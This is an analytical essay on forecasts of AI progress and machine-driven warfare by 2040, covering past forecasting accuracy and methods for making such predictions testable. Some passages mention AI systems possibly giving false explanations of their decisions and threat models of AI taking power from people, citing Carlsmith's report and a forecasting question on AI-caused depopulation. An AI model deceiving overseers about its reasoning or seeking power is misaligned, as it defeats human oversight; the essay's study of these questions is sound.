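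The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has revised its forecasts both later and earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over its own development in 2027. According to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, its model in December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034, while the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, himself estimated "around 2030". He added that the group's forecasts had been later than 2027 even when it published the scenario. Mother Jones reports that in November 2026 he told readers the intelligence explosion would apparently happen in 2027 "after all". The group's update that month, cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), has the same message in its title.

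The group was right to revise its dates as evidence came in, but its forecast moved later and then earlier again in about nineteen months, so it is very uncertain. Mother Jones calls METR's redacted report on Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm.

Differences in definition account for some of the spread between groups, so a date for "AGI" means little without the definition. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gives a median of 2030 for human-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts uses the same term, but the project counts only cognitive tasks. If robots still couldn't wire a house, that would delay AI Impacts' date but not this one. Under a looser definition, some researchers place the event in the past. In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 22.3 per cent said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii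 avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that could handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The percentage is imprecise because the poll had so few participants.

Selection probably accounts for more of it. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to forecast it in their free time, or to found an organization that does. They may also know more about it than a researcher who works on one narrow problem. The surveys can't separate these explanations, and comparing the groups' past forecasts with what happened is a better test.

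### Dear's probabilities

Dear runs an AI strategy company. His paper, written for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes war between 2035 and 2050. He gives probabilities for many of his forecasts and says they are subjective judgements, which makes the paper easier to examine than most writing about future war.

The paper also gives a date of 2040 that is most likely a mistake. Dear cites AI Impacts' 2023 survey for a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, but then quotes its description of this date as "down thirteen years from 2060", which would be 2047, the date in the survey. The participants who supplied years did give 2040, but Dear doesn't mention them, and the words he quotes describe the combined result.

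It affects his argument, because it moves the event from near the end of his fifteen-year period to the first five years. He also equates human-level machine intelligence, which means doing every task better than people, with weakly general AI, which means passing a few tests. He concludes from these dates that machines will probably surpass people at everything before 2035 or shortly afterwards, and that the period will therefore see "machine-leadership in all decisions". The survey he cites supports neither conclusion, since it gives a later date and its respondents were asked to ignore adoption. The newer survey's date of 2042 is much closer to his, but he could not have known about that survey.

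His own probabilities are more cautious than his descriptions.

| Dear's forecast | His probability |
|---|---|
| More technological progress by 2035 than in all of history so far | 60% |
| Between 2035 and 2050, automation ends countries' dependence on people for creating wealth and expanding armed forces | 40% |
| AI systems research, invent and build better than people can | 70% |
| A knock-out blow in war remains out of reach | 90% |
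| AI remains the servant of people and not their master | 95% |

He thinks it more likely than not that countries will still need people to expand their armed forces in 2050. Yet he also predicts, without giving a probability, that battlefield systems will have been "fully uncrewed" for a long time by then. Both could be true if uncrewed weapons needed many people to supply and repair them, but he doesn't describe such a war. He also predicts, again without a probability, that countries and companies will be "populating galaxies with AI-agents" by 2050, which is impossible because no spacecraft could reach another galaxy by then.

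Dear follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who held that war continues politics by other means. Dear thinks the purpose of war will still be to change an opponent's decisions when a machine calculates the odds. AlphaGo (he calls it AlphaZero) resigned a game against Lee Sedol when its estimated chance of winning fell below 20 per cent. States might likewise set a probability of winning below which they would stop fighting, and their enemies would try to work out what it was.

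He expects no quick victories if both sides have superintelligent machines. Defences would adapt to new forms of attack, a defeated country could turn to insurgency, and one with nuclear weapons could strike back even after losing all hope of winning. But he thinks a country that alone had superintelligence would be "all but assured of victory". His 90 per cent figure therefore depends on how likely it is that only one country has superintelligence, and he gives no probability for that.

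Dear expects superintelligence early and thinks Clausewitz would still recognize the wars that follow. Zweibelson expects it decades later but thinks it will make war incomprehensible, perhaps under a single machine authority with no human politics left for war to serve. They differ mainly over whether people will keep deciding what wars are for. Dear's answer is his 95 per cent figure, for which he offers little argument. On his account, leaders would set a machine's objectives while giving heavy weight to its advice, and the fighting would be too fast for them to approve individual trade-offs. Leaders who couldn't judge that advice might keep the right to decide but have little influence on the decision, as reportedly happened with some of the officers who approved targets in Gaza.

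### The Army War College's "highly likely"

Frazier and four fellow officers wrote their report between October 2023 and May 2024 as part of a master's degree, and it does not represent US Army policy. The abbreviation in its title stands for what the US military can change when it designs a force, from doctrine and training to facilities and policy. The officers interviewed experts, reviewed published research and used network analysis to map how their topics were connected. They also used the nominal group technique, in which members of a group write down their ideas separately before discussing and ranking them. They used AI tools such as ChatGPT to help with the research and say they validated the answers.

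Their main finding is that human-machine integration is "highly likely (71-85%)" to fundamentally reshape the character of warfare worldwide, in every military function, between 2030 and 2040. The range comes from Kesselman's List, which assigns a percentage range to each phrase so that readers don't have to guess what "likely" means. The percentages express the team's judgement and were not calculated. The officers also rated their confidence in their analysis as moderate and warned that new information could change it. This rating is separate from the probability, because an analyst can think an event very probable while admitting that the evidence is thin.

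The scale gives a precise probability for a vaguely defined event. A generous judge could say that drones had already reshaped warfare in Ukraine before the period began, while a strict one could decide in 2040 that nothing fundamental had changed because infantry still held ground. A range as narrow as 71 to 85 per cent means little when the answer depends this much on who is judging.

The report's details also describe a much less radical future than the headline suggests. One expert it quotes compares the human role to a quarterback's, calling plays for the machines to carry out. The officers think it almost certain that soldiers will train with "microlearning", or short lessons on narrow skills. They think AI is unlikely to be fully capable of ethical decisions, empathy and adaptive learning by 2040, a combination they call artificial wisdom. They also expect that military leaders will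 probably learn to interpret the machines' output, which is close to the opposite of a war beyond human understanding.

### Questions about understanding and war

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked participants whether users of typical advanced AI systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a system's choices, meaning that the AI would correctly explain its internal decision-making in a way people could follow. Sixty-one per cent thought this unlikely or very unlikely, and 20 per cent thought it likely or very likely. On another question, the median answer was an even chance that at least some advanced systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

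The more hopeful answer for 2043 may reflect expected progress or easier wording, since "at least some" systems is a lower standard than "typical" ones. Both questions depend on the machine explaining itself, so a participant could expect better tools to let researchers read a model's internal computations and still doubt that the model would describe them truthfully. A participant who answered "very unlikely" might have been thinking of systems too complex to trace or systems that give false explanations. Neither question measures how many researchers expect machines whose ideas no human could grasp.

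There is even less about war. AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, and none of them was a war between states fought by machines. The nearest was the manipulation of public opinion, which 79 per cent of respondents said deserved substantial or extreme concern. That figure isn't a forecast of cognitive warfare, because people may worry about something terrible even if they think it unlikely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reported the views of foreign-policy experts in July 2026. They might know more about war than AI researchers do, but the questions were about who would have the most capable AI in 2035 and who would govern it.

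AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so its date also doesn't account for how much armies will delegate to machines. A machine able to run a military campaign would count towards that date even if every government refused to use it. The survey excludes tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, and commanding troops may be one of them if soldiers or voters insist that a person be held responsible for deaths.

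## How accurate earlier long-range forecasts were

Forecasters have been predicting new machines and new kinds of war for more than a century, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Their record is relevant to forecasts for 2040 but hard to interpret. *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a 2019 review by the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, concludes that there is surprisingly little to learn from past forecasts. Many were too vague to judge, and few came with a probability. In most cases nobody could check whether a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, would have done just as well.

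### Military technology for 2020

The most relevant study is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 predictions of what would happen by about 2020, such as "A mortar round will be precision guided". The predictions came from five sources from the 1990s: a magazine article, a think-tank report, an army project, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon and a novel.

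Ten assessors scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), each judging only the subjects they knew. When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti usually adopted the prevailing score, giving extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score for all 81 statements was 0.76.

| Kind of technology | Average score |
|---|---|
| Sensing and collecting information | 0.95 |
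| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Weapons for targets out of sight | 0.75 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Weapons for targets in direct view | 0.50 |

The 38 statements about information, in the top three rows, averaged 0.87, and the 43 about physical effects averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti calculate that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But their test treats the statements as independent, and many of those about command describe parts of one idea, a shared electronic picture of the battlefield. If that idea had failed, many of those statements would have failed together.

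Their scoring was generous. A technology counted as available if someone had built a complete system and qualified it through tests, if a company offered it for sale, or if any technologically advanced country used it, even experimentally. Most assessors therefore gave full marks to the prediction that a tank, gun or mortar would operate unmanned. The tanks fighting in Ukraine still have crews, so a high score doesn't show that a technology changed war.

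Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to assess, and they removed the forecasters' caveats. They turned "It is possible, if research goes well" into a plain assertion that the technology would exist. Removing the caveats makes the forecasters look more confident than they were, and could raise or lower their apparent skill depending on how the doubtful cases turned out.

There is no baseline for comparison, and some of the statements were easy to get right. One, from a 1996 report, was that a cruise missile will be stealthy, but the US Air Force already had a stealthy cruise missile in service by then. Kott and Perconti shortened and reworded the statements, so the original passage may have been more specific.

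The study also leaves out technologies that the forecasters missed, so a writer who correctly predicted ten weapons but missed fifty others would get a perfect score. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this and warn that failing to foresee a weapon can be as serious as expecting one that never arrives.

All ten assessors were civilian scientists employed by the US Army. They knew the subject well, but their employer has an interest in showing that long-range research planning works. They also gave their scores before 2020, so a technology that arrived between then and 2020 could have counted as a failure.

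The most important limit for the 2040 predictions is that Kott and Perconti did not score forecasts about how armies would fight, though they write that many of these seem "exceptionally prescient". A forecast can be right about technology and wrong about other things. Kott and Perconti praise the "uncanny accuracy" of some of the technology in *The War in 2020*, a 1991 novel by Ralph Peters, then a US Army intelligence officer. But in the plot, American troops help the Soviet Union, which broke up the year the novel was published, fight enemies armed by Japan.

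### Why another study found a 14 per cent success rate

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether predicted events happened on time. According to Kott and Perconti, each forecast gave a year, and it succeeded only if the event occurred within 30 per cent of the forecast interval before or after that year. A forecast made in 2000 about 2020 has a 20-year interval, so the event had to happen between 2014 and 2026. About 38 per cent of forecasts for the next ten years passed this test, but only 14 per cent of longer ones did.

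The difference in scoring rules probably explains much of the gap between 14 per cent and Kott and Perconti's 0.76. For example, O'Hanlon expected computers to be in wide use on the battlefield by 2020, and American units were already tracking one another on screens during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. That forecast is correct under Kott and Perconti's rule, since the technology arrived "in 2020 or earlier", but it would be wrong under a rule like Fye and colleagues' because it came true 11 years before the window opened.

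The fall from 38 to 14 per cent is still informative, because long-range forecasts failed more often even though they were allowed a larger error. A five-year forecast can miss by up to a year and a half and still count as correct, while a twenty-year forecast can miss by up to six years. Fye and colleagues found that events were as likely to come earlier than predicted as later, so adding a few years to every forecast would not correct the problem. They also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

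The year 2040 is 14 years after 2026, so an event forecast for 2040 would have to happen between about 2036 and 2044 to pass the same test. The 14 per cent rate comes from forecasts of roughly this length, because Fye and colleagues discarded those of more than 20 years as outliers. The rate is too low for claims that something will happen "by 2040", because they are also correct if the event happens earlier. But it is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives 2040 as the date of a particular event.

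### What forecasters in 1967 expected by 2000

Forecasts about computing were also the most accurate in an older set. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future*, asked a panel to grade them and found that fewer than half were good and timely. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50 per cent or less in each of the other eight fields, including defence.

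*Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that a panel of eight rated the forecasts of widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes among the highest. The lowest-rated forecasts included human hibernation, excavation with nuclear explosives, and inexpensive, reasonably effective ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

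Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their main list, but this might mean only that they thought most of the innovations had a good chance. Muehlhauser therefore inferred their confidence from a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, meaning a chance of between 17 and 83 per cent. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than that, they must have given each item more than an 83 per cent chance, but about 45 per cent came true.

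Albright suggests that steady trends in the cost and power of computers, already visible in 1967, made the field easier to forecast. Such trends are much less useful for predicting what people will do with computers.

### Singularity forecasts that have fallen due

Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge's thirty-year deadline for superhuman intelligence passed in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. METR later estimated that GPT-4 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half minutes. GPT-4 contained more factual knowledge than any person has, but it was not superhuman in Vinge's sense, and no runaway growth in intelligence followed.

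Vinge's more specific range, 2005 to 2030, has not yet ended. In notes from 2003 added to *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a later printing of the same essay, he said the range still seemed reasonable. He said only that an arrival outside the range would surprise him, so even an arrival in 2035 would not strictly contradict his forecast.

The predicted event is also hard to define. Vinge allowed for people becoming superhuman through close links with computers, and thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could "probably max any written intelligence test in existence". The forecast could have been judged fulfilled in 1993 by that standard. But Vinge considered an intellectual runaway the essence of the singularity, and the thirty-year version of the forecast was wrong by that stricter test.

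Kurzweil has made many more dated predictions, so his record is easier to study. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made for 2009, mostly in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He rated 115 of them (78 per cent) entirely correct and only three wrong. Volunteers organized by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged about half of his forecasts for 2009 right and half wrong. In 2020 a second group graded 105 of his statements about 2019 and rated more than half false.

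The volunteers came largely from a forum whose members take the singularity seriously, so hostility probably doesn't explain their scores. Kurzweil made both sets of forecasts in the same book, and those for twenty years ahead were less accurate than those for ten. Much of the disagreement about his record concerns words such as "most" and "commonly". For example, he predicted that in 2009 people would create most text by continuous speech recognition. The software existed by then, but most people still typed.

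Kurzweil predicted that "unmanned intelligent airborne devices" would dominate warfare in 2009. Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine, so he was right about the kind of weapon but about sixteen years too early. He was only partly right about the intelligence, since most of those drones still have a human pilot. A reader in 2012 could reasonably have called the forecast a failure, but would have been wrong to conclude that such a war would never come.

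### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes most past forecasts of AI as ineffective, but makes an exception for Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, which plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line to the correct year.

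Russell and Norvig had an agreed rating scale, thirty years of data and a clear threshold. They also forecast only two years ahead, so their success is weak evidence that extrapolating to 2040 will work. No comparable scale exists for general intelligence or for skill at running a war.

More recently, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of how well AI would do on several benchmarks a year later. The forecasters expected the best system to score about 13 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50 per cent. Progress was slower than they expected on a test of whether image recognition could resist deliberate tampering.

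The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar bias in a tournament it held in 2022. It asked AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions, when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median answers were 2030 for the specialists and 2035 for the superforecasters. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. On average, the specialists had given this an 8.6 per cent chance by then, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

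These results undermine the idea that forecasters can avoid error by always choosing a later date. However, they come from forecasts made only one to three years ahead, and success in mathematics may not carry over to military command.

*AI 2027*, the scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027, by contrast overestimated the pace of progress in 2025. In early 2026 its creators estimated that the measurable quantities it had forecast for 2025 had advanced at very roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a well-known programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best result was about 75 per cent. Its creators judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on track.

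At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That is a small error for such a radical forecast, and progress has since accelerated. But the team graded its own forecast, and so far it has graded only the opening months, when the scenario had AI improving much as it already was, so the prediction of runaway improvement is still untested.

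### Predictions about war itself

In their 1993 article "Cyberwar Is Coming!", the analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt wrote that cyberwar might be to the twenty-first century what blitzkrieg, the fast armoured attack of 1939 and 1940, was to the twentieth. By cyberwar they meant fighting by knowing more about the enemy than the enemy knows about you and by disrupting its communications. Hacking was only one way to do this, but "cyberwar" soon came to mean attacks on computers.

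The political scientist Thomas Rid replied in an article and then a 2013 book, both called *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*. Following Clausewitz, he argued that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose. No cyber attack on record met all three conditions. He classed the known attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which are all older than computers.

The two sides were largely predicting different things. Rid has been right so far about war fought by hacking, and Bateman's finding that cyber attacks did little damage in Ukraine supports him. A critic could object that Rid would not count an attack as violent if it crippled a country without hurting anyone. Arquilla and Ronfeldt were partly right about information, since drones and sensors have made it very hard for either army in Ukraine to move unseen. Their comparison with blitzkrieg has been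 a poor guide because both armies have these tools and the war has become a slow one of attrition.

O'Hanlon reviewed his own forecasts in 2018. In his 2000 book, he had divided military technology into 29 categories and expected revolutionary change by 2020 in only two, computer hardware and software. He concluded that he had been broadly right but had underestimated robotics. He wrote the book partly to dispute claims that a general revolution in warfare was under way, so his record supports caution about such claims. But he was sometimes too cautious. For example, one of the statements Kott and Perconti took from his book was that networks would not be able to distribute imagery on the battlefield, which armies now do routinely.

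Even correct forecasts of technology were little help in predicting who would win wars. By 2020 American forces had much of the sensing and networking equipment that forecasters described in the 1990s, but the Taliban, who had hardly any of it, took Kabul in 2021.

In *The Future of War: A History* (2017), the historian Lawrence Freedman examines about 150 years of predictions about war. He finds that writers repeatedly expected a surprise opening attack to win a war quickly, and gave too little thought to what would happen if the enemy kept fighting. Many of them wanted to change policy, so they described disasters that their own proposals would prevent. One of the best forecasters was the banker Ivan Bloch, who argued in the 1890s that modern rifles and artillery would force armies into trenches and make war ruinous for everyone. He was right about the trenches, but governments did not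 see the danger and stop going to war, as he had hoped they would.

Freedman thinks prediction fails mainly because the future depends on choices that people have not yet made. He discusses examples but doesn't calculate how often forecasters were right, and someone could assemble a history of successful predictions from the same period. Still, the pattern he describes closely fits the 2040 predictions. Many of them come from people who want their own country to buy the machines, and assume that the faster side will win at once.

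### Political forecasts over 25 years

Political events can sometimes be predicted decades ahead. In 1988 and 1997 the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other informed people to estimate the probability of events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The last forecast period ended in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. Participants judged which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers after a test explosion, and the 1997 group also judged where borders would change.

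Specialists on nuclear weapons did very well. They gave Pakistan, North Korea and India average chances of 71 to 75 per cent of becoming nuclear powers within 25 years, while the non-specialists gave them little more than 50 per cent. All three countries later tested weapons and declared themselves nuclear powers. The specialists were also more accurate than a rule of always predicting no change. Most other studies lack such a comparison.

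A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024), measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that didn't. Given two random forecasts, one about a country that went nuclear and one about a country that did not, specialists had assigned the first a higher probability 98 per cent of the time at five years and 97 per cent at 25 years. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On borders, the figure fell from 86 per cent at five years to 75 per cent at 25, and specialists did no better than anyone else.

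Tetlock and colleagues adopt an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists know how to look for them. But borders change for many different reasons, so an expert on one dispute may know little about the next.

The evidence is thin. Only four nuclear specialists took part in 1988 and eleven in 1997, and they made their judgements quickly. Only three countries acquired nuclear weapons. The specialists gave Iran a 52 per cent chance of doing so within 25 years, but it had not declared itself a nuclear power by 2022. Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance. The 2040 predictions are about fast and general change, so the forecasters' success does not necessarily carry over to them.

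### Which kinds of claim have a good record

Forecasts made ten to thirty years ahead have been most accurate when they predicted that a particular information technology would exist. They have been less accurate about physical machines, and worse still about exact dates. The prediction that armies will be able to buy software that finds and attacks targets by itself well before 2040 is therefore the kind that usually comes true, and drones in Ukraine can already do part of this. Forecasts like the one that ground robots will replace infantry by then have often failed, because the hardware has to work in mud and under fire, in addition to the software working.

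No study gives a success rate for forecasts of how far machines will take over decisions in war. The outcome depends on the choices of many governments and commanders, so these forecasts are more like forecasts of border changes than of nuclear tests. Narrower questions might be easier to forecast. For example, whether a country will allow its air defences to fire without human approval depends on a few things specialists can study, such as its equipment, its laws and the threats it faces.

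Forecasts of when machines will surpass people in general ability have a poor record. Good predicted such a machine too early, while many forecasters in the 2020s have predicted specific abilities too late. Good's error is weak evidence that such a machine will never exist, just as years of failed forecasts about chess were weak evidence that people would always beat computers.

The record of earlier forecasts doesn't help in judging the claim that war will pass beyond human understanding. Nobody has published a check of old forecasts about whether people would understand their machines, and most people who make the claim today have not said what would count as it coming true.

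## How to test a forecast for 2040

Two people could both accept today the forecast that by 2040 machines beyond human understanding will wage mostly digital war, and still disagree in 2041 about whether it had come true. To make the forecast testable, they would have to agree now on what evidence would settle the matter, when to collect it and who would judge it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that forecasting targets commonly need to be specific and unambiguous to be useful, and suggest that vague targets may explain why most past AI forecasts did badly.

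### Turning the forecast into questions

The forecast makes four claims, and the table gives one possible resolution criterion for each. The deadline for all four is 31 December 2040, and the judges would report within a year.

| Claim | Resolution criterion | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | An AI planner beats teams of experienced staff officers in at least 70 of 100 wargames with equal forces | Umpires who don't know which side is the machine |
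| Machines wage the war | In the deadliest war between states in 2036–40, more than half of strikes had no individual human approval | A council with access to a random sample of strike records |
| People can't understand them | Analysts study the main targeting system for 30 days with full access, then correctly predict fewer than half of its choices in 200 new cases, with four options in each | The same council, using cases from an independent laboratory |
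| The war is mostly digital | In the same war, attacks on networks and data caused more than half of the days that equipment and infrastructure spent out of action | The same council, advised by engineers |

The last three questions need a council because nobody publishes the figures. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) suggests a "resolution council" that would make a subjective judgement when a question has no other source for its answer. Its members should be appointed before anyone knows the results, or each side will nominate people likely to favour it.

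Settling three details in advance would prevent arguments later. An operator who approves only a search area and a type of target, as can happen with long-range drones, has not individually approved the strike. If no two states fight a war in those five years, the last three questions are void, because the forecast is about what war will be like, not whether one will happen. If an army won't open its records, the answer is "unknown", not "no".

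However, overly precise wording can artificially narrow the range of scenarios that count, as the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on whether AI systems might permanently take power from people. For example, a machine that defeated a country by blockade, without a single strike, would not meet the second criterion, although most people would say it had waged a war.

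### What the two proxies leave out

Nobody can measure "beyond understanding" directly, so the third question uses failed prediction as a proxy. This proxy fits complexity best of the four senses of incomprehensibility and does not cover speed at all. The analysts have 30 days, so a system too fast to follow in battle could still count as understood. They might also predict its choices from patterns in its past behaviour without knowing the reasons behind those choices.

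The proxy can also be wrong in the other direction. A system that chose at random between equally good targets would be hard to predict even if everyone fully understood it. The grandmasters taught by AlphaZero matched its move in 47 per cent of the final puzzles, so a 50 per cent threshold would narrowly classify it as incomprehensible, even though one of them could clearly explain a missed idea. The comparison is rough because the players chose from all legal moves rather than four options, but it shows how easily a test can wrongly classify a system as incomprehensible when it is only a stronger player.

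The proxy for "mostly digital" measures how long equipment and infrastructure are out of action. It leaves out deaths, so a war that killed a hundred thousand soldiers could still be classed as mostly digital. The proxy also omits spying and propaganda, which rarely disable equipment or infrastructure. Anyone who counts Ukraine's remotely piloted drones as digital weapons needs a different proxy, chosen before the results are known.

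### Multiplying the probabilities

The next step is to give each claim a probability on the assumption that the claims before it have come true. The figures here are illustrative and are not estimates. Suppose a forecaster gives machines a 60 per cent chance of beating the officers. If they do, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that machines will choose most of the targets. If both happen, she gives a 40 per cent chance that the analysts will fail to predict the system, and if all three happen, a 30 per cent chance that the war will be mostly digital. The probability of the whole forecast is then:

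0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036

So she should give it a probability of 3.6 per cent, although none of her four answers was below 30. Most people would probably guess higher. *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* describes experiments in which people judged how likely several things were to happen together. For most participants, a model based on a weighted average predicted the answers better than multiplication did, and that model systematically gives probabilities that are too high. A simple average of her four answers would be 45 per cent.

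*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used the same method, with ten steps, to estimate the chance that by 2043 AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. The steps included inventing the algorithms (60 per cent), getting the running cost below $25 an hour (16 per cent) and avoiding derailment by war (70 per cent). Multiplying all ten probabilities gave 0.4 per cent. The essay contest judges who had set the question put the chance between about 10 and 45 per cent.

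### Why the product can be too low

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Even if every step had a 90 per cent chance, the chance of all ten happening would be only 35 per cent. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 90 per cent likely, so an author can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Carlsmith lists this as one of three possible biases in his own calculation, which multiplied six probabilities and gave about a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year after making the report public, he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent.

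Another bias comes from the difficulty of imagining that the earlier steps have really happened. The forecaster's 50 per cent for delegation might be based on armies as they are now. If she pictures a world in which a machine has just beaten experienced officers in 70 wargames out of 100, she may decide that armies would be eager to use it and raise the figure to 70 per cent. If the same exercise leads her to raise the third figure to 50 per cent and the fourth to 40, the product becomes 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.084, more than twice the original.

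Linked steps can also lower the product. Armies may delegate most readily to machines whose behaviour they can predict. If so, widespread delegation would be evidence that people understand the machines fairly well. If she cut her third figure to 25 per cent for this reason, the product would fall back to 4.2 per cent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly say that progress towards transformative AI would make war and regulation more likely, and so make the later steps in their forecast harder.

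The remaining bias Carlsmith identifies arises because the conclusion can come true even if one of the steps fails. Read literally, the 2040 forecast doesn't require machines to be better than officers, since an army might delegate to mediocre machines. The forecaster gave a 40 per cent chance that machines would not beat the officers. If she puts the other three steps at 20, 30 and 30 per cent in that case, this route adds 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0072, or about 0.7 percentage points. The other three steps have no such alternatives, because the forecast itself includes them.

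Adding routes can inflate a forecast, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Someone who lists ten independent routes to an event and gives each a 5 per cent chance will conclude that the event has a 40 per cent chance. Carlsmith also notes that an argument with very few steps can hide how many things have to go right. A sensible check is to estimate the whole forecast directly as well, and to look for the step responsible if the two answers are far apart. The corrections that raise the illustrative figure bring it to about 9 per cent, so the method's bias is real, but correcting for it does not justify a confident forecast.

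### Signs to look for in 2028, 2030 and 2035

People who disagree about a forecast for 2040 can start testing it sooner by looking for earlier events that are much more likely if the forecast is right than if it is wrong. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested a way to find such events by asking experts to draw simplified networks of linked forecasting questions. In assessments by eight highly skilled forecasters, the average question for 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) applies the method by linking four questions about the nearer future to one that closes in 2100, about whether AI will reduce the human population to below 5,000.

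The next table is a similar exercise for the 2040 forecast, with a hypothetical believer who gives the forecast a 60 per cent chance and a sceptic who gives it 3.6 per cent. All the probabilities are illustrative, and each row shows the effect of one result alone.

| Indicator | Chance of a yes if the forecast is right, or wrong | Believer's 60% becomes | Sceptic's 3.6% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
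| By the end of 2028, an AI planner wins at least half of 100 wargames against staff officers | 75% or 40% | 74% if yes, 38% if no | 7% if yes, 2% if no |
| By the end of 2030, a state at war makes at least a tenth of a year's strikes without individual human approval | 80% or 20% | 86% if yes, 27% if no | 13% if yes, 1% if no |
| By the end of 2035, analysts fail the 30-day prediction test on a military system in use | 70% or 25% | 81% if yes, 38% if no | 9% if yes, 1% if no |
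| By the end of 2035, network attacks cause at least a quarter of the lost days in a war between states | 60% or 10% | 90% if yes, 40% if no | 18% if yes, 2% if no |

The new probabilities come from Bayes' rule, which says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. For the sceptic and the 2030 indicator, there are two ways to get a yes. The forecast could be right and the indicator come up yes, which has a probability of 0.036 × 0.8 = 0.0288. Or the forecast could be wrong and the indicator come up yes anyway, which has a probability of 0.964 × 0.2 = 0.1928. The sceptic's new belief is the first as a share of the total:

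0.0288 ÷ (0.0288 + 0.1928) = 0.13

Before the result is known, the believer should put the probability of a yes at 56 per cent and the sceptic should put it at 22 per cent. The indicator is a fair test because these probabilities differ. The wargame is a weaker test, because a sceptic can accept that machines will plan well and still doubt that armies will let them choose targets. If all four results were yes and each were independent evidence, the sceptic's confidence in the forecast would reach 82 per cent. The results are not fully independent, since an army with a better planner would probably automate more of its strikes, so the sceptic's confidence should change by less than this.

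A yes moves the believer and the sceptic in the same direction but can widen the gap between them. In 2030, a yes widens it from 56 percentage points to 73, while a no narrows it to about 26.

Evidence from real disagreements suggests that early tests may do little to settle the matter. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together sceptics and people worried about an AI catastrophe by 2100. The typical pair differed by 22.7 percentage points on how likely that was. Learning the answer to one of the best questions the project found for 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by only about 1.2 points. Most of their disagreement was about what would happen later, and a believer in the 2040 forecast might likewise expect the big changes only after 2035.

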